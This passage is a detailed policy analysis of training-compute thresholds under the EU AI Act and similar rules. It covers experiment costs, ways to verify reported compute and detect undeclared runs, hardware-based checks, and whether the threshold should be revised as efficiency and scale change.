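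A single run at 10^25 FLOP costs $10.5 million to $21 million on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and the same rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. To measure how much each of nine techniques adds to a model, researchers would train one model with all nine and nine more that each leave out a different technique. The ten runs would cost $105 million to $211 million and take about six months if done one after another on 16,384 H100s. At the lower price of $7 million a run that Erben and colleagues cite, they would still cost $70 million. Salaries, testing and failed attempts would be extra.

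Ten runs would give only a partial answer. Two techniques may work well together but do little separately, so leaving them out one at a time can mislead. Testing every combination of five techniques would take 32 runs and cost roughly $340 million to $670 million. Researchers would also need to repeat some runs to find out how much results vary by chance. Frontier models now use more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten runs at 10^26 would cost between $1 billion and $2 billion, and developers might have moved on to other methods by the time the runs finished.

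### What smaller runs can replace

Researchers can learn a great deal about loss, the measure of a model's prediction errors, from much cheaper runs. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many small runs, then use it to predict the loss of a large one. A hundred runs of 10^21 FLOP use 10^23 FLOP in total and cost $105,000 to $211,000, about 1% of the price of a single run of 10^25 FLOP. But predicting the loss at 10^25 FLOP from these runs means extrapolating to 10,000 times the compute of each one.

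Larger experiments require less extrapolation, but their cost rises quickly. To compare an old training method with a new one, researchers could train five models with each method, ranging from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, with each model using about 3.2 times as much compute as the one before. The ten runs would cost about $31 million to $61 million, with more than two-thirds of that spent on the largest pair. Without that pair, the experiment would cost $10 million to $19 million, and researchers would have to extrapolate by a factor of only about three. Such a study would be expensive for a public body, but much more realistic than ten runs at full size.

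What a model can do is harder to predict than its loss. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe forecasts that predict the loss first and then convert it into accuracy on a task, often with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = d + a/(1 + e^(−b(L₀ − L)))

Accuracy stays near a floor, d, while the loss is well above L₀, rises steeply around L₀, and then levels off. Suppose the task is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent, and the true values are d = 0.25, a = 0.75, b = 20 and L₀ = 2.0. Three small models with losses of 2.4, 2.3 and 2.2 would score about 25.0, 25.2 and 26.3 per cent. On a test of 1,000 questions, nobody could reliably distinguish these scores from guessing. A large model with a loss of 1.9 would score 91 per cent. The small runs would predict the large model's loss well but show almost nothing about its ability.

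Real results can be less regular than this curve. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite tests on which accuracy levelled off while loss kept improving. Step-by-step reasoning can also improve results on tasks where making the model larger had, on its own, stopped helping. An experiment on small models might therefore make a technique look worthless because those models can't yet use it.

Small experiments can also make a technique look better than it is. Erben and colleagues report that models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a mathematics test. Researchers later raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent by fine-tuning it on good synthetic data, using about 2 per cent as much compute as its original training. Even a 125-million-parameter model reached 63 per cent. Yet small models appear to lack the flexible reasoning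 that larger ones show across subjects, so someone who looked only at the mathematics scores might greatly overestimate how much the extra training had improved general capability.

Post-training is the most promising subject for a regulator's own experiments, because researchers can start from a published model without paying for pre-training. The calculations for Tülu's preference tuning would take about 350 H100-hours, or $500 to $1,100 at the same prices, excluding the cost of producing the answers and ratings. Reinforcement learning can cost much more. Repeating it would cost $2.1 million to $4.2 million if it took 20 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP total, the share post-training took for DeepSeek-R1. These experiments would measure what a technique adds to an existing model, but not what a larger or better pre-training run would have added.

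Developers run many small experiments before a large training run, so an official could ask for the results instead of paying for new experiments. A developer might reasonably refuse, because those results are among its most valuable secrets. The results would also need careful interpretation, because the developer chose the experiments to improve its next model, not to measure the effect of compute in general.

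### The regulator's own costs

Regulators need people to review the data they collect. If 15 companies had filed every quarter, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have received 60 notices a year. It would also have had to check detailed answers for each notice that reported a planned run or cluster. Such checks require staff who can recognise when a developer has used the wrong peak speed or counted inactive parameters, and AI companies also want to hire people with those skills. Erben and colleagues argue for a permanent body with its own technical experts, which would build up this knowledge in a way that a committee meeting once or twice a year couldn't.

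It is hard to decide how many experts such a body needs. In 2025, Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026. Their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007. If an expert needed two weeks to review each model's documentation and worked 46 weeks a year, one person could almost keep up with 25 models a year, but 2,007 would take 87 people. Evaluating the models themselves would require more staff, as well as computing hardware.

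The authority also has to store the data it collects securely. The bureau called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register, yet proposed that companies send their first notices by email. Secure storage includes restricting which employees can open a file, recording who did, and protecting the system against foreign intelligence services. Many of these costs are fixed, so an authority that supervises five companies may spend nearly as much on security as one that supervises 50.

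The damage from a leak depends on what the file contains. A competitor could learn little about how to build the model from a total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It could learn what the developer found in its experiments from the architecture, the mixture of training data and the training methods. Those experiments can use far more computation than the final run, and a competitor with these details could skip some of them.

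Documents about security may be the most dangerous if stolen, because a thief who learned who holds a model's parameters and how the company protects them could use that information to try to steal the model. An official who needs to check these arrangements could read the documents on the company's premises and keep only a record of the conclusions. This would take more staff time and travel but leave less to steal.

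## Checking reports and estimating unreported runs

Officials have to decide whether to believe the compute figures they receive. Finding large training runs that nobody has reported is a separate task, because officials don't know which company to ask. Erben and colleagues discuss methods for both. Most of these methods can give officials good reason to question a developer, but few can prove that a report is false.

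### Comparing two estimates of the same run

The easiest check is to compare the hardware-based estimate with the parameter-based one. The official needs the chip-hours, utilisation, number format, active parameters and token count. If the two estimates agree, an accidental error is unlikely.

Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. They also warn that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. Neither figure helps much with a model close to a compute threshold. If one estimate is 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other is 2 × 10^25, they differ by only a factor of 2.5 but fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. The official would have to ask for chip logs and the measured utilisation of each stage.

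An honest report can also show a more than twofold gap, as Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 8B do if the official has to guess the utilisation.

Electricity use provides a third estimate. Suppose a developer reports 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and 32,000 megawatt-hours for a run on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The official divides the energy by the average power per chip to get the chip-hours. To estimate average power for xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI started with the H100's maximum of 700 watts. It multiplied this by 2.03 for other equipment and 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then took three-quarters of the result because chips draw less than their maximum during training. This gives about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the developer's electricity would have powered 25 million chip-hours, enough for 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

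Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, uses lower factors of 1.82 and 1.08. With the same three-quarters, these raise the result to 4.4 × 10^25. The energy check would therefore show that a report of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for this run was far too low, but it couldn't show whether 3.3 × 10^25 was exactly right. The check also requires meter readings, not an energy figure that the developer calculated from its compute total.

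All these comparisons are better at finding mistakes than lies, because the developer supplies the inputs. Erben and colleagues also suggest comparing information from different developers, which would make the check more reliable but not certain.

### Records from compute providers

A compute provider's billing records don't depend on the developer's honesty. An official who can lawfully obtain them can work out an upper limit on the size of a run from the chip-hours billed and an assumed utilisation. The run may have been far smaller, because the customer may also have used the chips for other work.

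Such a limit can more easily show that a small developer stayed below a threshold than that a large one misreported its compute. A company that rented 1,000 H100s for 150 days could have performed at most about 7.7 × 10^24 operations at 60 per cent utilisation in a 16-bit format. If it had no other chips, its model was below the EU threshold. A company that rented 16,384 H100s for 90 days could have performed 5.0 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. It might truthfully report a run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations, having used the rest for experiments and for answering customers' questions. Denain and Wu found that final runs take a minority of research spending, which suggests that gaps like this are normal.

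The compute provider could lower the limit by identifying which jobs were training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that detects AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. The software was 95 per cent accurate across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their jobs.

Even with honest customers, this software could produce many false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them training, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would correctly flag 19 training jobs and wrongly flag 49 others. Some of the 19 might be trial runs, which the EU's rules exclude.

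These records exist for some leading developers but not others. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, so there may be no outside records of their runs.

Erben and colleagues add that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need help from other governments. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their compute providers for the records and submit them as proof.

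### Comparing test results with reported compute

Models trained with more compute tend to do better on tests, so an official can also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, without the developer's private records. Epoch AI collects the scores of models whose training compute it knows and, for each test, fits an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score. It then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score on each test and takes the median as its estimate.

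To measure the method's accuracy, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5.0. The table gives some of the results.

| Model left out | Known compute | Estimate from test scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
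| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25, or 4.6 × 10^25 with the smaller Llama models also left out |

The second and third models were below the EU threshold, but their test scores suggest they were above it. An official who relied on this method would have wrongly suspected both developers. A developer that trains efficiently gets better scores from the same compute, so an accurate report can look too low. Distillation has a similar effect, because the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count.

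The curves also go out of date as training methods improve, so Epoch AI didn't use them to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute, because that model came out later than the ones it did use them for. It also doesn't use them for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on how much compute they use when answering. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method is much less useful than it was in 2024.

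Erben and colleagues suggest using test scores to spot-check models that developers report as clearly below the threshold. If a developer reports 10^24 FLOP and the estimate from test scores is 3 × 10^25, the gap is far larger than the method's usual error. The official would have good reason to ask for the chip logs.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

To find undeclared runs, officials could require compute providers to identify large customers, keep a register of large clusters, or rely on employees to report violations. Only the protection of employees who report violations is well established in law.

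Under a customer identification rule, compute providers would check who is renting large amounts of computing power, who owns the customer and what the customer plans to do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues warnings when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold, without seeing the customer's code or data. This would show officials which customers could have trained a large model. Many of them would only be running services for users, so officials would still have to ask how they used the chips.

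The AI Act doesn't require compute providers to identify their customers. The US Commerce Department proposed such a requirement for foreign customers in 2024 but hadn't issued a final rule by January 2025.

A register of clusters would also cover companies that own their chips. Erben and colleagues would build one from public announcements, such as Meta's statement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and from mandatory reports by cluster owners and chip sellers. The duty to report clusters under Executive Order 14110 ended with the order. The order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second was also too high to identify everyone who could cross the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. A cluster of 16,384 H100s has about a sixth of the capacity that triggered reporting, but it can perform 10^25 operations in about 18 days.

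The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive is a partial substitute. It requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and other data to a European database. These reports could show officials where large facilities are, but not which AI models their customers trained.

Outsiders can already identify the owners of many AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it had located contained only about 15 per cent of the chips. Its search covered only large, visible sites, so a government with access to permits and electricity records could probably find more facilities.

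Satellite images can usually reveal a site with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, but smaller sites are much harder to recognise. This limit comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the part of verification most likely to fail as compute thresholds are lowered. Spreading training over many sites would make detection even harder.

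Employees may know about a run that leaves no public trace. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects them from retaliation and requires confidential ways to report. Erben and colleagues leave it to the authority to decide whether employees of AI companies need more protection.

California's SB 53 also bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. It protects staff who assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer who only calculates training compute may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

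An employee can also be honestly mistaken. Someone who sees 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on an internal dashboard may not know that the figure includes failed experiments, which the EU's rules exclude. An official who receives such a report should therefore request documents and check the figure before accusing the developer.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute from outside

Epoch AI has no power to demand records, but it publishes data on thousands of models. If a developer has announced a model's training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's parameter count and the amount of training data, because a hardware-based estimate often requires a guess at hardware utilisation. When developers disclose too little for either method, it estimates compute from test scores.

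ImageGPT, a model for generating images that OpenAI published in 2020, is a simple example. OpenAI said that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 days on a V100 chip, but not which number format it used. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format, which gives a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30 per cent:

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch AI labels its estimates by their uncertainty. It is 90 per cent sure that the true value is within a factor of three for a "Confident" estimate, ten for a "Likely" one and about 31 for a "Speculative" one. If only the utilisation is guessed, an estimate is usually still "Confident", which would give ImageGPT a range of 2.7 × 10^21 to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the number format is also unknown, the label can drop to "Likely", with a range of 8.1 × 10^20 to 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Even the top of that range is below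 the EU's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models.

The uncertainty matters more for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time, and gives it as an example of a speculative estimate. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is from well below the EU threshold to well above the American one. In its separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI labels the same estimate "Low-precision" and reserves "Speculative" for weaker cases.

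That list dates from mid-2025 and contains 33 models, but Epoch AI rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. Eight entries have no figure, and Epoch AI included them because of the models' performance and the hardware their developers had. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

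Epoch AI found another 22 models that were probably below 10^25, but it couldn't rule out that they were above it. The two lists would be a good guide for an official deciding which developers to question, but they wouldn't be enough to prove that a particular developer should have notified the Commission.

### Less disclosure and the closed models of 2026

Developers have become less open about the information needed for these estimates. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, found that training data and training compute were among the topics companies were most opaque about. Stanford University (2025) reported an average score of 40 out of 100 and a decline in transparency.

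Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, but estimating its training compute with the parameter-based formula also requires the number of training tokens, which the developer may keep secret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* finds that developers of open models tend to disclose more than others, but describes DeepSeek and Meta as "quite opaque".

Outsiders often have neither number for closed models. In July 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released by xAI a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, but warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. That many chip-hours would give 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation of the chip's peak 16-bit speed and 5.3 × 10^26 at 60 per cent. Either total would put Grok 4 above both the EU and American thresholds,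 if the chip-hours are roughly right.

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a training-compute estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Its comparison of open and closed models lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026, without a compute figure. As of 3 December 2026, none of the ten most recent publications listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* is an estimate of a 2026 model's training compute, though one tests two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The list is weak evidence, since an estimate could appear in a database without a separate publication.

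*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, gives a figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", which Anthropic released in 2026. The figure is an informal guess within a forecast of future model sizes, so an official shouldn't treat it as evidence that Anthropic crossed a threshold.

Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity better than the size of its individual runs. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time, measured in electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. OpenAI used about half of its compute that year for research and training. At 40 per cent utilisation, half of those chips could perform 2.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. OpenAI could have used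 this capacity for a single run, for more than 20 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or mostly for small experiments.

Officials also can't assume that a company's newest model used the most compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 probably took more once experiments are included.

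### Checks built into the hardware

As of April 2026, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical way to verify reported compute or detect undeclared runs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The paper reviews 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI chips. The table summarises those most relevant to training compute.

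| Readiness | Mechanism | New chips needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Works now | Compute providers' billing records; recognising training jobs when customers cooperate; rough monitoring of power use; on-site inspection | No |
| Needs engineering | Customer identification; a registry of chips; software that checks where a chip is | No |
| Needs research and development | Adapting the counters already on chips | No, but they are easy to tamper with |
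| Needs research and development | Secure circuits or a separate secure processor that counts operations | Yes |
| Needs research and development | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Possibly only new firmware |
| Speculative | A system in which several parties must approve a run before the chips will start it | No prototype exists |

On-site inspection is the most developed way to check a developer that owns its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, and seven of them include inspectors. An inspector could count chips and compare meter readings with the developer's logs. But inspections take a lot of staff time and can't provide continuous monitoring.

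Power monitoring also works now, but only as a rough guide. A training run draws a lot of power steadily for weeks, but a climate simulation can too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

Counting operations on the chip itself would give a more direct measurement. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can access them through the chip's firmware. They might be good enough for a regulator working with cooperative companies. For stronger protection, designers have proposed new hardware, either thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip or a separate processor placed next to it in a sealed enclosure.

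The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If work had started in April 2026, chips with these mechanisms would come into wide use between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, the EU's threshold may have changed several times.

Even a perfect counter wouldn't produce the figure the law requires, for the same reasons that chip logs don't. The developer would still have to explain which operations belonged to the model.

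A cryptographic proof of training could supply some of that explanation. During the run, the developer would regularly save the model's parameters and record the data used. A checker would later repeat selected parts of the run and compare the results with the saved parameters. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $110,000 to $210,000 in chip rent at the prices used earlier. The checker would need access to the parameters and training data, so one proposal is to repeat the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Researchers haven't yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

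Secure areas on existing chips could in principle let a developer prove a fact about its training, such as the total compute, without revealing the model. But on the H100, these protections don't yet cover jobs that run on several chips at once, and frontier training runs use thousands.

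## Revising the threshold as training changes

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training changes. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also spend more on each generation of models, so more models exceed a fixed threshold every year, and a regulator with a small staff has reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues add that society adapts, so a capability that worries officials today may worry them less once defenders have the same tools.

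Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If officials want to cover every model that can, say, help with a cyberattack, they have to lower it as developers need less compute to produce that ability. If they want to focus on the most advanced models of the day, they have to raise it as the largest training runs grow. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold, but its underlying concern with systemic risk favours lowering it.

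### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers usually express efficiency gains as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single capability scale, and then related capability to compute with this formula:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability score and F is its training compute. The slope, k, measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Llama models, chosen because the models within each family share the same methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

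The plausible range is wide, from 1 to 50, mainly because k was estimated from only 12 models. The estimated yearly saving is about 5 times using only the first Llama family, 4 times using only Llama 2, and 20 times using only Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also had to assume that the saving is the same at every scale. If methods improve faster for runs of 10^25 FLOP than for runs of 10^21, a regulator can learn little from the average about the models that matter most.

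*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress, 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, its author measured how quickly the minimum compute used to reach it fell. The median rate across levels was 16 times a year, and an average using the author's subjective weights was about 60. The author expected roughly 20 times for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

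Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. MIRI's author looked at the model that reached each level with the least training compute, while the central estimate from Ho and colleagues is based on the most capable models, however much compute they used. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods instead, their estimate rose to 9 times a year, with a range from 3 to 40. MIRI's figure may also be too high because newer models often reason at length before answering, so their scores depend partly on compute that developers have moved from training to use.

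Both estimates exceed the older figure of about 3 times a year, which MIRI attributes to a 2024 paper covering pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The time in years for a tenfold saving is ln 10 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly rate. The last column below assumes each rate held steady for three years after negotiators agreed on the EU threshold.

| Yearly saving | Time for a tenfold saving | Compute needed in December 2026 to match a 10^25 FLOP model of December 2023 |
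|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6 times | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP |

If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, a threshold that followed one level of capability would already be below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to identify ordinary general-purpose models. The 16-fold rate in the last row is hard to believe. A run of 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP takes about 1,700 H100-hours, which cost at most about $5,000 to rent, and it seems unlikely that anyone could match a leading 2023 model for that amount. The 16-fold rate may apply just after a capability first appears, when the easiest savings are still available.

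Lowering the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP would also bring in old models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which newer models have long surpassed. Erben and colleagues mention that a regulator could exclude them by adding a condition on the date of development, though this would make the rule more complicated. They would rely on the Commission's power to designate smaller models individually and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

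They prefer a rising threshold partly because they think training compute grows faster than efficiency, though they warn that the measurements are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of 4 to 6. That is faster than the older estimate of efficiency growth but slower than the newer ones. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, a developer whose methods are a year ahead can match a rival that uses six times as much compute, and ranking models by compute would be a poor way to find the most capable.

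### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, 25 of which have a compute estimate. Of those 25, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26 FLOP) exceed 10^26. The Claude figure is speculative, and by Epoch AI's reasoning, it could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Grok 4, which isn't on the list, also exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

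The number has almost certainly grown since, but developers disclose too little for a reliable count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projects how many models will exceed a given threshold. It starts from the expected size of the largest training run each year, assumes other models will be spread out below it much as they were in the past, and counts those above the threshold. The median projection is about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

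A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off and only three models a year come close to the largest run, gives 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. An aggressive one, in which the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030, gives 80 and 528. These figures cover only models that Epoch AI considers notable, and they count a base model and its post-trained versions once. The omissions matter more for a threshold far below the largest runs. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, but considered only 156 of them notable.

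The median projection implies about 68 new models a year above 10^26 FLOP between 2027 and 2030. Whether that is too many depends on what the regulator intends to do with them. An authority that only records notifications can set a much lower threshold than one that evaluates every model.

Growth in the largest training runs may also slow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the largest run keeps growing 5 times a year, its share of that computing power will double annually, which can't continue for long. Grok 4 was still the largest known run a year after its release, although the trend implied a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth has slowed or developers have stopped disclosing their largest runs. A regulator would need to know which before raising a threshold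 in line with the trend.

### Whether the EU should move to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think 10^25 covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that officials should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Microsoft's *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* makes the same request. Microsoft considered the threshold too blunt and wanted the Commission to change it before the duties began on 2 August 2025. The company has a commercial interest in fewer duties, whereas the Joint Research Centre commissioned Erben and colleagues to advise on applying the Act.

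The strongest argument for raising the threshold to 10^26 is that 10^25 no longer identifies unusual models. When negotiators chose 10^25, perhaps two to four models exceeded it. By mid-2025, 33 did, some of them well behind the leading models. Raising it would also match the number used in California, New York and South Korea, although developers would still have to follow different rules for counting compute.

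However, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed Erben and colleagues' target of 10 to 20 models. In mid-2025 it would have covered two known models and perhaps a few of the eight without an estimate. Under Epoch AI's median projection, it would cover about 30 by the start of 2027. It would have been too high when they proposed it and could soon be too low, because any fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated when the number of models above it triples in a year.

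A higher threshold could also exclude some of the best models. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, for which its mid-2025 list gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP that could be wrong by several times. If both the conclusion and the estimate are right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have excluded GPT-5, which Ho and colleagues rank above every other model in their table. The Commission would then have had to designate OpenAI's leading model individually or rely on OpenAI to concede that it had high-impact capabilities.

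Mistakes are also easier to correct when the threshold is too low than when it is too high. If it is too low, the provider of an unremarkable model has to notify the Commission but can contest the classification with test results it already holds. If it is too high, the Commission has to find the dangerous model, gather the evidence and designate it, usually after release. This difference favours keeping the threshold at 10^25 unless notifications take up so much staff time that officials neglect the largest models. The published evidence doesn't show whether this has happened.

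With a threshold of 10^26, officials would also lose data, because providers of models trained with compute between the two figures would no longer have to notify the Commission before or during training. The AI Office could still ask for their technical documentation, which includes training compute, but it would have to know which providers to ask.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act but had not done so by 27 July 2026. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year. Compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so each review would have to allow for a doubling before the next one. But Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three, so a change could take effect just as the next review began.

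Frequent changes also make planning harder. A developer could start a run below the threshold and finish it above a new, lower one. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish a non-binding forecast of the threshold's likely range. The forecast would help most when the threshold rises steadily, and least after a sudden improvement in methods, which might require an emergency change.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

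Training compute now tracks capability only loosely on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. At their average value of k, moving from the EU threshold to the American one, a tenfold increase in compute, raises a model's expected score by 0.39. GPT-5, in its highest reasoning setting, scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. That difference of 0.56 is larger than the expected effect of the tenfold increase, even though GPT-4.5 probably used more training compute than GPT-5.

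OpenAI's small reasoning models are a more extreme case. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably used less than 10^25 FLOP because they are small. Yet o4-mini scores 2.47 in its highest setting, compared with 2.26 for Claude Opus 4, which may have used more than ten times the EU threshold. The tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which suits OpenAI's small models, and the compute figures are rough. Even so, a rule based only on training compute would probably have covered Claude Opus 4 but not o4-mini, despite o4-mini's higher score.

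Reinforcement learning trains a model on tasks the developer can score, such as solving equations or writing working programs, and early gains can take little compute. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers mostly kept their existing base models and improved them with post-training that used little compute, because capability would rise while the compute total barely moved. They saw no sign of this in 2025. If developers instead expand reinforcement learning until it uses as much compute as pre-training, the EU's total will reflect it, because the Commission counts the compute used to generate answers during training. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but this may have been an exception, since Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

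The training total excludes compute at the time of use, often called inference compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for 99,000 tokens, it uses at least a hundred times as many, and may solve a problem that it would otherwise have failed to solve. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish such long reasoning from running many attempts in parallel and choosing among them. If a model solves a programming problem in 20 per cent of attempts, making ten independent attempts and using a reliable test to choose a correct one raises its chance of success to 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent, without changing its training compute.

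The benefit is smaller when attempts repeat the same mistake or nobody can recognise the right answer. But results in programming and in finding security flaws can often be checked, and officials worry about misuse in both areas. The hardware for this kind of use is also growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for total computing capacity.

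Erben and colleagues answer that companies further down the supply chain add these techniques, so a threshold for model developers needn't cover them. This is only partly convincing, because OpenAI and its competitors train models to reason at length, sell them directly to users and offer settings that control how long the models reason. A regulator could ask for test results at several of those settings. The Model Documentation Form already includes the compute needed for a sample task, but officials would also need to know how performance changes as that compute increases.

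### The criticism that compute predicts risk poorly

Sara Hooker anticipated much of this evidence in her 2024 critique of compute thresholds. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, she argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that data quality and optimisation matter as much as scale, and that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold has a clear scientific basis. She also expected fixed thresholds to become obsolete quickly.

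They accept much of this but reply that a threshold only has to select models for a closer look. They propose setting it at whatever level covers the 10 to 20 largest models. This is a clear administrative rule, but it doesn't address Hooker's question, because the number would depend on how many models officials have time to examine. A model just below the cutoff could be as dangerous as one just above it.

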